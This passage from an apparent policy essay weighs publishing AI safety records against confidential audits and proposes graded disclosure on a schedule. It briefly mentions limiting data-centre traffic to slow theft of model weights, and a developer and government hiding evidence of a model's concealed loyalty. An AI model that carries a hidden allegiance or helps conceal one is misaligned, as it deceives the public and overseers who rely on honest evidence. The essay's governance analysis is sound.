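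The third argument is that publication would slow the race between companies, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can quickly copy. This depends on everyone taking part. A company that published alone would give away its methods and get nothing back, and a country that was alone in requiring publication might worry about the same thing. Near-total publication would therefore need a law, and probably an international agreement.

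The main risk of publishing is theft. Keeping a model's weights secret is difficult but conceivable. For example, if a data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte file of weights would take at least 23 days. A limit like this wouldn't protect an idea short enough to explain in a paragraph. A secret project with enough chips could use published training methods to build a dangerous model without the oversight that publication was supposed to bring.

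Requiring companies to publish every embarrassing result immediately could also discourage them from running the tests that reveal problems. New York's employers had a similar incentive not to commission audits, and one person interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues thought company lawyers would resist any document showing that the company knew about a harm. A law that made companies publish everything would also have to specify which tests they must run.

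### The case for leaving details to auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* starts from the opposite position, that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Companies in other industries routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and potential buyers under strict terms, so AI developers could keep such details from the public and still show them to selected outsiders.

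As with system cards, the case for secrecy is strongest for details that could help someone make a weapon. Theft is another good reason for caution, because a company can't take back a secret once it is out. Competition is a weaker reason, though a company might not spend a billion dollars on a training method if it had to share it with rivals immediately.

The main difficulty with leaving it to the auditors is that they still depend heavily on what developers agree to show them, so much of it could be left to the developer. New York's audits also show how little an independent auditor can establish without access to the tool. The paper proposes deeper audits and more independent auditors, which is right but will take years. Until then, a company shouldn't be able to cite future rigorous audits as a reason to publish less. The paper itself says that companies could and should publish more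 than they do.

### Publishing some records now and others later

Most of this dispute is about records that differ a great deal, and a single rule for all of them would be a mistake. Under graded disclosure, different readers receive different amounts of detail, and some of the detail becomes public later. A schedule might look like this:

| Record | Who sees it at once | When the public sees it |
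|---|---|---|
| Number of tests and incidents, and which models they involved | Everyone | At once |
| An unrepaired security flaw | The developer, affected organisations, assessors and regulators | After the repair, or on a fixed date |
| Secret test questions | Assessors and vetted researchers | When the test goes out of use |
| Training methods | Assessors and regulators | After a set period, perhaps two years |
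| Model weights and weapons instructions | As few people as possible | No set date |

The dates make this schedule different from what companies already do. A company that removes a passage today usually doesn't have to say when, or whether, the public will see it. Under the schedule, the company would have to publish the passage on its date unless it persuaded an outside body that the danger remained. Two years might be too short for some training methods and too long for others, but people could debate a specific number, which they don't have now.

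Grading can also make a record easier to read. Peljto and colleagues suggest letting public registers link to model cards, so that most readers would see a short entry and specialists could open the technical document behind it. The hospital, the researcher and the voter could then start with the same entry and read as much detail as they need.

The weakness of these grades is that someone has to assign them, and the most contested systems tend to get the most secret grade. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI, for example, puts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a section the public can't see. Companies would be similarly tempted to classify an embarrassing result as a security matter. A public list of everything withheld, with a reason and an expiry date for each item, would let outsiders challenge the classification without seeing the contents.

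Graded disclosure doesn't fully answer the argument about power either. A government and a developer that both wanted to hide a model's loyalty could agree to keep the evidence in the secret grade and leave it off the list. The best protection short of publishing everything is to give full access to readers neither can dismiss, such as a court or assessors from several countries, and let them tell the public when they have found something, even if they can't yet say what.
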